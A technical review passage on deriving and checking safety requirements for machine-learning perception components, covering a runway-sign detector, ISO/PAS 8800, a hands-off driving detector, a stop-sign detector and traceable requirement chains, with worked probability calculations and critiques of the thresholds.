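A neural network may not be the best way to reproduce the tables exactly. Boniol and colleagues converted the five tables into binary decision diagrams, which answer a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and store identical branches only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory in the tables, take 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, and on average ran more than three times as fast as the networks on a desktop computer. With these diagrams available, most of the reason for using a network disappears for encounters with one intruder. The diagrams lack the scores needed to handle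 several intruders, and adding them would make the diagrams much larger. Christensen and colleagues' networks also lack these scores because they learned only the winning advisory.

### Deriving numbers when there is no table

Most machine-learning components have no equivalent of the ACAS Xu tables to copy. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of KBR and NASA's Ames Research Center, uses a safety assessment to derive requirements for a network that detects "No Entry" signs near a runway. The network checks each camera image for the sign, and a simple rule determines whether it has been detected in enough images to alert the pilots.

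The safety assessment rates a faulty alert as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. It allows at most one faulty alert per thousand flight hours. A fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, assigns part of that allowance to missed signs. Adjusted for an average of two signs per flight, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

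Aviation's software standard does not accept failure rates for programs, but Pai assigns one to the network because the images it gets wrong occur at some rate.

The system decides on the basis of 12 images. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots, with a pilot who takes three seconds to react and brakes that slow it by 6 m/s², needs about 66 m to stop. The detection range is 85 m, which leaves a little over a second for all 12 images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the rule needs at least *k* detections, the probability of no alert is

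$$P(\text{no alert}) = \sum_{i=13-k}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Pai chooses *k* = 6, so seven misses prevent the alert. To stay within the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, *p* can be at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. The probability of no alert is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000.

The result depends on the formula. An earlier assessment of the same braking system used a different approximation and arrived at five detections and a miss rate of 0.19. Pai's formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those values, which is twice the limit.

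The 0.124 also becomes the limit on the network's generalisation error, meaning its error rate on images it has not seen before. Nobody can measure that rate exactly, so Pai uses a standard inequality to work out how many test images are needed:

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^{2}} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to one in a thousand. These values require 26,393 independent images. The calculation turns generalisation, which engineers often leave as a general aim, into a number that can be traced to the hazard.

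One derived requirement, which fits poorly with the others, limits the "tolerable miss ratio" in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which permits two misses but not three. In the same model, a network that misses exactly one image in ten would have three or more misses in about 11% of sets. The network would therefore regularly fail this requirement while meeting the one from which it was derived.

The most doubtful assumption is that misses are independent from one image to the next. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so if glare hides it in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image means that one sign in ten gets no alert, which is 500 times the limit.

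Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that independence is assumed only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the system with realistic, correlated images. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", which is true only if misses are independent. A developer could meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still fail the limit for the whole system. Checking the system limit directly, using the bound for failure-free records, would take about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a missed alert.

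The method also leaves out false alarms and robustness to disturbed or abnormal images. Pai says that leaving out false alarms makes the current requirements too optimistic. For future work, Pai suggests counting robustness failures as part of the same 0.124. Allowing for failures caused by fog or a dirty lens would then leave less room for errors on ordinary images.

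## Hands-off driving: deriving requirements from the properties listed in ISO/PAS 8800

Pai devised a method for one aircraft function. The car industry has had a published procedure for deriving such requirements since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", ranks below a full international standard. This one covers electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds.

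ISO/PAS 8800 sets few fixed requirements. ISO explains that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on either the product or the development process. The document instead gives developers principles for building a safety argument for their own project and a method for deriving their own requirements. A team at the chip maker Qualcomm has published a worked example of that method for a detector that determines whether a driver may let go of the steering wheel.

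### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, where hardware or software departs from its specified behaviour. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. Engineers usually call this field SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

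*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with potholes. If nobody has specified that an automated car must slow down for potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, and an ISO 26262 analysis will not produce a requirement about them. The paper also points out that ISO 26262 expects engineers to correct every error they find, which isn't possible for a perception system. For example, if a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m, engineers can make failures rarer, but enough testing will always find another.

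ISO 21448 therefore allows some risk to remain if the manufacturer sets a criterion for how much is acceptable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) lists the principles behind such criteria. One is the transport principle that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to a competent human driver or the existing system. A comparison with something people already accept can thus set the overall limit on risk, even if engineers derive every requirement below it from scratch.

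A trained component needs both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that corrupts a network's parameters, while ISO 21448 covers a network that misreads a wet road without any such fault. Mickle and Nelson, in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a slide deck for a software vendor's webinar, trace an AI component's insufficiencies to its data, its design and its requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance falls outside ISO 21448 because it doesn't need to understand the traffic around it.

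Two definitions narrow the scope. An "AI system" is any item or element that uses at least one AI model, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that this definition is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act. "Safety" refers to physical injury or damage to health, as in ISO 26262.

### The derivation workflow

The developers first describe the AI system, including the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have allocated to it, its functional requirements, its interfaces and its input space, which is the range of situations and inputs it has to handle. They also go through a list of generic safety-related properties, such as robustness, and consider whether a shortfall in any of them could cause harm.

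The developers then refine the existing requirements or derive new ones for the application, including measures for when the car is on the road. They must be able to trace each requirement to its origin, and they need evidence that it deals with the problem it came from. Mickle and Nelson list several AI-specific issues at this stage, including how many samples are needed for training or testing, how many false alarms and misses to allow, and deliberate attacks such as a defaced stop sign.

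Finally, the developers report any shortfall they can't remove to the engineers responsible for the wider system. For example, if a detector confuses a motorway with the road beside it, those engineers might add another sensor or exclude such stretches from the ODD. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) likewise stresses repeated feedback between the AI system and the safety concept of the system around it. Findings from safety analyses and from cars in service also restart the process, and a modified AI system needs approval again before returning to the road.

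An allocated requirement comes from the analysis of the same vehicle, one level up, although the engineers there may have copied it from an earlier model. Neither ISO's public summary nor Mickle and Nelson's slides give requirements from past products a separate place in the workflow. A team that inherits a figure from an earlier car could therefore refine it correctly without anyone asking whether it still suits the new one, as happened with the alignment requirement on Ariane 5. Having to justify each requirement offers some protection if the team justifies the inherited figure as well as its own refinements.

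### The twelve properties

Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists twelve safety-related properties and states whether each concerns the model, the system, the development process or the organisation. ISO describes them as a subset of the general AI properties in its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

| Property | Ordinary engineering meaning | Scope in Annex D |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Performance holds up when noise, blur or similar disturbances affect the input | Model, system |
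| Generalisation capability | Performance holds up on inputs that were not in the training data | Model, system |
| Reliability | Performance stays consistent over time in normal conditions | Model, system |
| Resilience | The system recovers after a failure or disruption | Overall system, organisation |
| Controllability | A person or another system can intervene | Overall system, organisation |
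| Explainability | People can find out why the system gave an output | Process |
| Predictability | People can anticipate what the system will do | Model, system |
| Alignment | The system pursues what its designers intend | Process |
| Justified design decisions | Developers can give sound reasons for their choices | Process |
| Maintainability | Developers can correct and update the system | Organisation, process |
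| Bias and fairness | Performance does not differ unduly between groups or conditions | Model, overall system |
| Distributional shift over time | The developers account for changes in the data the system meets | Overall system |

The list helps with the first kind of development uncertainty, whether the requirements are complete, because it prompts engineers to consider questions that a hazard workshop may miss. Workshop participants might decide that a car must recognise pedestrians without considering whether it recognises children as well as adults. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no obligations. Mickle and Nelson say only that requirements "may be necessary" for each property.

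No such list can guarantee completeness. The railway project safe.trAIn worked with 22 concerns. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a cross-industry technical report also known as TR 5469, groups risk factors under headings such as the degree of automation, transparency, changes in the environment, hardware problems and the maturity of the technology. It has no separate heading for bias or maintainability.

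The guidance on individual properties is also uneven. According to *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment, and its suggestions are still incomplete for large language models in vehicles. This gap matters less for a detector with one narrow task than for an assistant that takes spoken instructions from the driver.

### From an error probability to a test

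Developers also need a way to check each property that matters. Suppose the probability that a pedestrian detector misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must be less than one in a million per hour. This probability may be impossible to calculate for a neural network because the input space is too complex. Mickle and Nelson show how a developer can replace this requirement with two others. The quantitative requirement is that the network produces no such double miss in 100 million hours of driving. The qualitative requirement is that the developer demonstrates sufficient diversity, for example by including different types of pedestrian.

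The two numbers don't match exactly. By the bound for failure-free records, 3 million hours would support a rate of one failure per million hours at 95% confidence, while 100 million hours would support a rate about 33 times lower. The difference could be a safety margin, but the slides don't give a reason for it. Driving 100 million hours would take 100,000 cars about 16 months at two hours a day each, so a developer would have to rely largely on simulation or recorded footage.

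The demand for diversity matters because even 100 million hours of driving provide no direct evidence about wheelchair users if none appear on the test roads. "Sufficient" still needs a definition. The developer could set a minimum number of encounters for each type of pedestrian, since about 300 without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% for that type. The developer would still have to decide which types to count and whether 1% is low enough. Abbaspour and colleagues emphasise that ISO/PAS 8800 links each AI safety requirement to requirements on the datasets, so a demand for diverse pedestrians should lead to a specification of what data to collect.

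ISO's table of contents lists this kind of refinement under clause 9.5, on supervised machine learning. Clause 9.5.2 is about refined requirements "to manage uncertainty", and neighbouring clauses cover the input space, limits on insufficient outputs, and the design of metrics and thresholds. Mickle and Nelson present the pedestrian example under clause 9 as a whole and do not link it to 9.5.2.

### A detector that permits hands-off driving

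Abbaspour and colleagues apply the method to a Level 2 car, which steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Its hands-off feature is for use only within its ODD, for example on divided highways with clear lane markings. A perception module combines sensor data to judge whether the car is on a suitable road, and the car offers the feature only if it is.

The hazard arises when a car is on a motorway-like road close to a motorway. The module wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

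The team first analysed this event under ISO 26262, which rates severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. A higher controllability rating means the driver is less able to prevent harm. They rated the event S2 (severe but probably survivable injuries), E2 (a low probability of being in the situation), and C2 (normally controllable by drivers). These ratings give QM ("quality management"), which is below the lowest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The team therefore required no safe state for the car to enter when something goes wrong, reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe.

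Raising any one of the three ratings by one step would have given ASIL A instead of QM. Controllability is the most doubtful rating. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that drivers may not know the conditions for using the feature safely, which weakens the usual assumption that a supervising driver will step in. If so, C2 may be too optimistic, and QM may be too low.

Their ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings but led to a different result. The standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with both ratings above zero, however low the exposure. The team did not carry out that assessment and instead assumed, for the example, that the risk was too high and more requirements were necessary.

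The allocated requirement from this analysis is that the car must use diverse sensing methods to make sure it is inside the ODD. It contains no number. The team used it to derive nine requirements:

| Starting point | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Allocated requirement | Combine at least GPS, camera and radar to check the car's location |
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of up to 5 m, moderate camera noise, or light to moderate bad weather |
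| Reliability | Classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time by day and night, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Bias and fairness | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas, and across dry and wet roads |
| Safety analysis | Output a confidence score at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, request a driver alert and controlled slowing within 100 ms |
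| Insufficiency: poor calibration | Check the sensors every ten minutes, and recalibrate or switch sensors if the camera error exceeds 2 pixels or GPS drift exceeds 10 m |
| Insufficiency: accumulated drift | If the position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less |
| On-board measures | Combine sensor data at least ten times a second and adjust if one sensor drops out for more than 200 ms; limit speed if confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 ms |
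| Off-board measures | Update the map at least every 24 hours, or stop full automated operation unless a stored map overlaps by at least 95% |

Abbaspour and colleagues call the example a non-exhaustive proof of concept. The thresholds are illustrative, and no measurements support them. The example still shows what each starting point contributes. The ISO 26262 analysis required no safe state. The later safety analysis covered the case where the module fails to detect that the car is leaving the ODD, and it produced a requirement to alert the driver and slow down. The search for insufficiencies added checks on sensors that still work but have drifted out of calibration.

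Only three of the twelve properties appear in the table. Generalisation is missing, although it is arguably the most relevant to the hazard, because the training data may well not cover roads that look like motorways but aren't. A generalisation requirement might call for tests on such roads in regions that contributed no training images.

### Do the thresholds fit together?

The reliability requirement has two parts that appear to describe the same performance. If each output counts as a classification, at five outputs per second the module makes

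$$10 \times 3600 \times 5 = 180{,}000$$

classifications in ten hours. One error among them is a rate of about 0.0006%. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, or one every 20 seconds on average, so the second part is 1,800 times stricter than the first and makes it redundant. At ten outputs per second, the gap doubles.

The parts are consistent if "classification" means a less frequent decision. If the module made ten decisions an hour, perhaps one each time the car joined a different road, a 1% error rate would mean one error in ten hours. Abbaspour and colleagues don't say which meaning they intend, and a developer needs to know this to choose the test data.

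A third way of counting, which treats an unbroken run of wrong outputs as one false classification, would be dangerous. In a ten-hour test drive with six minutes on an unsuitable road, a module that always permits hands-off driving would be right 99% of the time and make one false classification. It would pass both parts of the requirement without ever detecting an unsuitable road, and at 100 km/h it would allow 10 km of hands-off driving where the feature should be unavailable. An average over all states hid a similar problem in the ACAS Xu networks.

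Separate limits for the two types of error would prevent this. Wrongly withholding the feature is mostly an inconvenience if the driver has not yet let go, while wrongly offering it leads to the hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a cautious design that prioritizes reducing false permissions, but their reliability requirement counts both types of error together.

The bias requirement depends on a similar choice. If the module must reach 99% accuracy in every area, accuracy can't differ between areas by more than 1 percentage point, so a requirement about 2-point differences adds nothing. It has an effect only if 99% is an average, because accuracy could then be 99.5% in one area and 97.5% in another, with five times as many errors in the second.

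The robustness and calibration requirements leave a gap. Developers test the module with GPS errors of up to 5 m, but the car recalibrates only when drift exceeds 10 m. A GPS error that grows slowly to 8 m, roughly the width of two lanes, is outside the tested range and does not trigger recalibration. The check for accumulated drift would also miss this error if it grew by less than 3 m in every 30-second period. Errors of this size matter because the module has to tell neighbouring roads apart.

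The two confidence thresholds also overlap if they apply to the same score. A fall below 0.80 triggers an alert and controlled slowing, so both have already begun by the time the score reaches 0.75, where the milder response of a speed limit begins. Either threshold helps only when the module's score drops. If the module mistook a side road for a motorway, as in the original hazard, but its score stayed high, neither threshold would trigger a response.

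Some of the protective responses could create new hazards. A car that slows to 10 km/h on a motorway may be hit from behind. None of the nine requirements covers that event or limits how often the car may slow down unnecessarily. The SMIRK team faced the same problem with ghost braking and recorded it as a hazard from the start.

The example is a short demonstration rather than a finished specification, and engineers could fix most of these problems quickly. Still, the problems show that starting from one property at a time can produce requirements that each seem reasonable but don't work as a set. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a complete and consistent set, so someone has to check the requirements against one another as well as against their sources.

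### Connecting the component to the vehicle's target

Abbaspour and colleagues propose setting the thresholds through testing. Engineers would measure the module's performance in many scenarios, estimate the resulting risk for the vehicle, and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they would tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again.

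At 100 km/h, the component's current limit of one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, a thousand times the vehicle's target rate. That may still be acceptable if 999 out of 1,000 false classifications do no harm. Some would only make the feature unavailable, and in many of the others the car would steer correctly anyway or the driver would react. But the example gives no estimates of these probabilities, so no calculation links the limit to the target. By the bound for failure-free records, 30 hours (3,000 km) without a false classification would support the component's limit at 95% confidence, while supporting the vehicle's target would take about 3 million km without an undesired event.

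Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and other measurable targets, and assigned them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They say nobody has such targets for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may look away from the road. ISO 21448 recommends dividing the risk this way but is vague about how to do it.

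ISO's description of the scope supports the factual part of the objection, because it leaves hazard and risk analysis to engineers at vehicle level. ISO says that other standards cover that work, and mentions ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving. Dividing the work between standards is reasonable, but it helps only if one of them explains the step in between.

Werling and colleagues offer their own framework, which BMW used for a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They explain the idea with three sensors and a rule that the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which are slightly higher than the observed rates so that a clean record doesn't count as proof of perfection. If the sensors fail independently,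 the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is the sum of three cases in which exactly two miss and one in which all three do:

$$p = p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1p_3(1-p_2) + p_2p_3(1-p_1) + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Testing only the complete system would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data. The same formula can also convert an acceptable *p* for the vehicle into a limit for each sensor, a division that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes.

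As with the runway signs, the saving depends on failures being independent. If some shared cause blinded two sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the overall miss rate would be about ten times higher, yet 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework addresses dependent failures in a separate step.

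Their objection also applies only to Level 3 and above. They argue that at lower levels a driver can correct most mistakes and simple devices can prevent the rest. In their lane-keeping example, a limiter stops the car from steering too sharply, and the driver corrects gentler departures from the lane. The manufacturer can then set a vehicle-level limit, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and test it directly on the road.

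Hands-off driving is formally Level 2, so this reply should cover the Qualcomm example. It isn't fully convincing there, because it relies on a driver who is ready to steer, and Abbaspour and colleagues did not measure how quickly drivers notice a mistake and take the wheel again. Their example also illustrates the objection, because the allocated requirement specified diverse sensing but not how often the module could be wrong, so the team had to set every threshold themselves. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body, defines the allocated requirements right after its introduction.

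### Revision of the standards

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, according to its record of the document. An early plan was to divide it into parts that would remain publicly available specifications, but in March 2026 ISO abandoned the proposal for the part on general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two replacement projects as full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Neither part's published scope mentions the twelve safety-related properties, so it is unclear where the list will end up.

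A technical report on using ISO/PAS 8800 may eventually provide more worked examples. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project that began in June 2026.

The cross-industry counterpart, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is also unfinished. Mickle and Nelson expect it to replace TR 5469. DIN's project entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for AI in safety functions that developers would use alongside their industry's functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

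## Stop-sign detection: from a vehicle-level limit to requirements on a trained model

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from a limit on how many stop signs an automated car may miss in 1,000 miles of driving, whereas the Qualcomm team started from an allocated requirement that contained no number. BSI published this worked example in January 2025 to show how the stages of ISO/PAS 8800 fit together for one component, a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images.

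In the example, software first cleans up each image. The network then draws a box around every object it finds and labels each box with a type of sign. A database combines these results with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

### From 1,000 miles to a single frame

The engineers responsible for the vehicle take four steps to reach requirements for the network:

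1. They use a safety analysis under ISO 26262 to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable.
2. They estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.
3. They use the camera's frame rate and the rules of the decision component to work out how many frames must contain a detection before the car responds.
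4. They use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to work out how far away it must find the sign.

Hawkins describes these steps but gives no figures for them. Numbers appear only in the three requirements that result:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- It must not report a stop sign where there is none, with an intended limit of 1% of frames.
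- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Nobody can check whether 95% is enough without the intermediate figures. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and suggest basing the limit on missed signs on a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The derivation would then start from a standard carried over from human driving, and somebody would have to measure how often such drivers miss stop signs. The railway researchers found it very hard to answer the same kind of question about train drivers.

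### What 95% of frames allows

Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and its camera takes 30 images a second. It covers 80 m in 5.8 seconds, so the network gets about 170 chances to find the sign. If it misses the sign in 5% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability that any given ten frames in a row are all misses is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or one in ten trillion. A decision component that needs only a few detections would almost never miss a sign.

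Suppose low sun makes the network miss one sign in 20 in every frame, while it finds the other 19 in every frame. If each sign appears in about the same number of frames, the average detection rate per frame is still 95%, but the car misses one sign in 20. With 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it misses five over that distance. Missing 5% of frames could also be harmless if the network misses each sign only for the first 4 m of the approach, because the car then finds it just 0.3 seconds late.

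Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, as with the runway signs in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, so real errors resemble the low-sun case more than independent errors. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) likewise calls the usual assumption of independent detections unrealistic for frequent updates from complex detectors.

*The missing link* (2021) addresses this problem in safety cases for perception. The hazard depends on a sequence of errors, but the network processes one frame at a time. The argument therefore needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence using the probabilities of error patterns in frames. This expression may have to change with the conditions, because rain, unlike clear weather, can make errors cluster.

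The stop-sign example has no such link. SMIRK's requirements partly provide one by limiting misses within five consecutive frames. Limiting missed signs as well as missed frames would be more direct. A 1% limit on missed signs would also be easy to test, since it needs about 300 representative trials without a miss, the same as the driverless train's target.

### A false-detection limit with three readings

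Hawkins words the second requirement ambiguously: where no stop sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The intended meaning is probably that the network must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. But a developer could read the 99% as the network's confidence score, which would permit any number of false detections at 98% confidence. Read literally, the sentence might even allow a false detection in up to 99% of frames. Paterson and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false detection to be less than 1% in each frame.

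Even a 1% false-detection rate per image is high for a camera running at 30 frames a second, because it averages one false detection every 3.3 seconds, or 1,080 an hour. Borg and colleagues allow SMIRK at most 0.1% false detections per image at 10 frames a second, or an average of one every 100 seconds.

The decision component has to filter out false detections. If errors were independent and the car braked only after three false detections in a row, it would brake unnecessarily about once every nine hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign can cause a false detection in every frame, so requiring more frames barely helps. Hawkins mentions another safeguard, combining the detection with the car's GPS position to judge how likely a stop sign is there. The acceptable error rate per frame therefore depends on which of these filters the car has.

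### Turning three requirements into one score

The network's developers need requirements they can train and test against. Hawkins combines all three into one performance requirement that the mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and lowering the threshold for accepting a box finds more signs but also produces more false detections. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision (the share of detections that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of signs that are found). A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

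Hawkins warns that developers must understand how a composite score reflects its parts. For example, with the numbers chosen here, a detector that finds 90% of signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90. It passes the performance requirement but falls short of the 95% from which engineers derived that requirement.

The score also depends on the share of test images that contain a stop sign. If one frame in 1,000 shows a stop sign, a detector that exactly meets the 95% and 1% limits makes 95 correct detections and 999 false ones in 100,000 frames, so fewer than 9% of its detections are correct. If half the test images show a stop sign, 99% of the same detector's detections are correct. None of the example's data requirements specifies what share of the images must contain a stop sign.

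The check on position has a logical gap. Hawkins proposes to calculate distances from the images and show that a box with too little overlap for the score also breaks the 1.2 m limit. Safety requires the converse, that every position error above 1.2 m produces too little overlap. Otherwise a model could reach 0.90 while putting signs in the wrong place, because the car can misjudge a sign's distance even when the box matches the sign perfectly in the image.

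A second model requirement, for robustness, is that the network must reach the same 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, though some, such as strong glare in dense fog, may never occur.

### Data from Germany and weights from a lorry

Hawkins derives five data requirements from the two model requirements. Images must be representative of those from the car's own camera and show signs found on UK roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. Every type of sign must have the same number of examples, and the data must include every viable combination of conditions.

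The team in the example then meets these requirements largely with existing material. Its roughly 52,000 images come from German roads and a different camera. Hawkins accepts the camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical, but the requirement also covers the camera's position on the vehicle, which is missing from the justification. To meet the UK requirement, the team removes German signs that do not apply in Britain. The remaining images still lack British signs that Germany doesn't have, and they don't show what changes when traffic keeps to the left.

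There are also fewer images than cases to cover for the last requirement, since 43 classes of sign and 1,728 combinations of conditions make 74,304 cases. The team adds synthetic samples, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. To meet the balance requirement, it discards surplus speed-limit signs and merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class.

The network starts from the learned weights of a system for an autonomous lorry. Hawkins argues that the driving scenes are similar enough for these weights to speed up training without compromising safety. Safety depends less on this similarity argument than on the one for the images, because the team retrains the network and tests the result. The tests should reveal whether the weights suit the car badly, but they can't reveal that the training images come from the wrong camera or country if the test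 images do too.

### The verification evidence

People outside the development team assemble the verification images. The images include extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The tool DeepCert then uses tests and formal verification to measure how much haze the chosen model can tolerate. The model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

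That result can't yet show that the robustness requirement holds, because nobody has matched 0.5 to "low", "medium" or "high" fog. Paterson and colleagues call their version of the plot illustrative and say the argument works only if 0.5 exceeds the fog expected in normal operation. If it doesn't, Hawkins suggests that the developers could renegotiate the allocated requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. In both works, the network is also meant to be as good as a competent driver in fog, but neither gives data on drivers.

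DeepCert's proofs cover limited haze applied to the images in the verification set, not every image the camera might take. The proofs concern the label the network gives a sign, so Paterson and colleagues would use another method to verify that small changes do not stop the network from drawing a box around the sign.

The tests have to run again when the model moves to the car's computer, because that computer may need a lighter version that stores the model's weights less precisely, which can reduce performance.

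### AMLAS and what it leaves open

The example follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021 and that the SMIRK team used. AMLAS has six stages. Engineers define the component's role and its allocated safety requirements, translate those into requirements on the model, and then set requirements on the data. They then train a model, verify it on new data, and check that it still works in the finished system. If they find a problem at any stage, they may return to an earlier one.

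Each stage includes a template for part of the safety case, drawn as a diagram of claims, reasoning and evidence with blanks for the project's details. Using these templates is also a form of reuse. Paterson and colleagues warn that reused arguments can be dangerous in an unsuitable setting, and they offer the templates to keep the general structure separate from one application's details.

AMLAS deals mainly with whether the model meets its requirements and whether the evidence supports that. It assumes that the wider safety process has already given the component the right requirements, but this can turn out to be wrong once the system is in use. For example, a decision-support system for prostate cancer could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The design-stage analysis had missed this hazard, and the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis after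 clinical use revealed it.

The method also provides little information on where thresholds come from. Hawkins and colleagues list several sources for the acceptable level of risk, including an existing system, standards and expert opinion. Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that AMLAS lacks detailed guidance on structuring a model's requirements, judging them, and demonstrating that they trace back to the system's requirements. Paterson and colleagues still consider how to define precise metrics an open question.

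A team without such guidance may take a number from a worked example, as the SMIRK team did with its 93%. A team could copy the 95% and 0.90 from the stop-sign example just as easily, but those figures are no more firmly tied to a level of risk than SMIRK's.

### York's attempt at a traceable chain

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing links for a lane-centring system. In their example, a car 1.8 m wide drives at a steady 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a 3.7 m lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

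They reject conventional requirements such as "when lane markings are visible, output their positions" because these don't specify how often the network may fail. In their format, a requirement states its context, a metric and threshold, the number of inputs it applies to, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence needed. The requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames doesn't state a permitted probability of failure or the confidence needed, and it sets no limit on consecutive misses.

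| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe drivable area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Misjudge the sideways position by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; extrapolate from old lane markings for at most 0.94 s |
| Network as a component | Keep position errors within the same limit; go fewer than 94 frames in a row without detecting a marking |
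| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

A table in the study links each requirement to the one above it and to the paragraph that justifies the step. Readers can therefore trace the accuracy figure to its source, which they cannot do for the 95%, and see that the accuracy figure is weaker than it looks.

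Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors persist, and let the chance of failure grow by 5% with each frame. They require a probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the failure lasts for 143 frames. Multiplying the chances for the individual frames reproduces their limit on the initial error rate *p*:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(1.05^{\,i}\, p\right) < 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.027.$$

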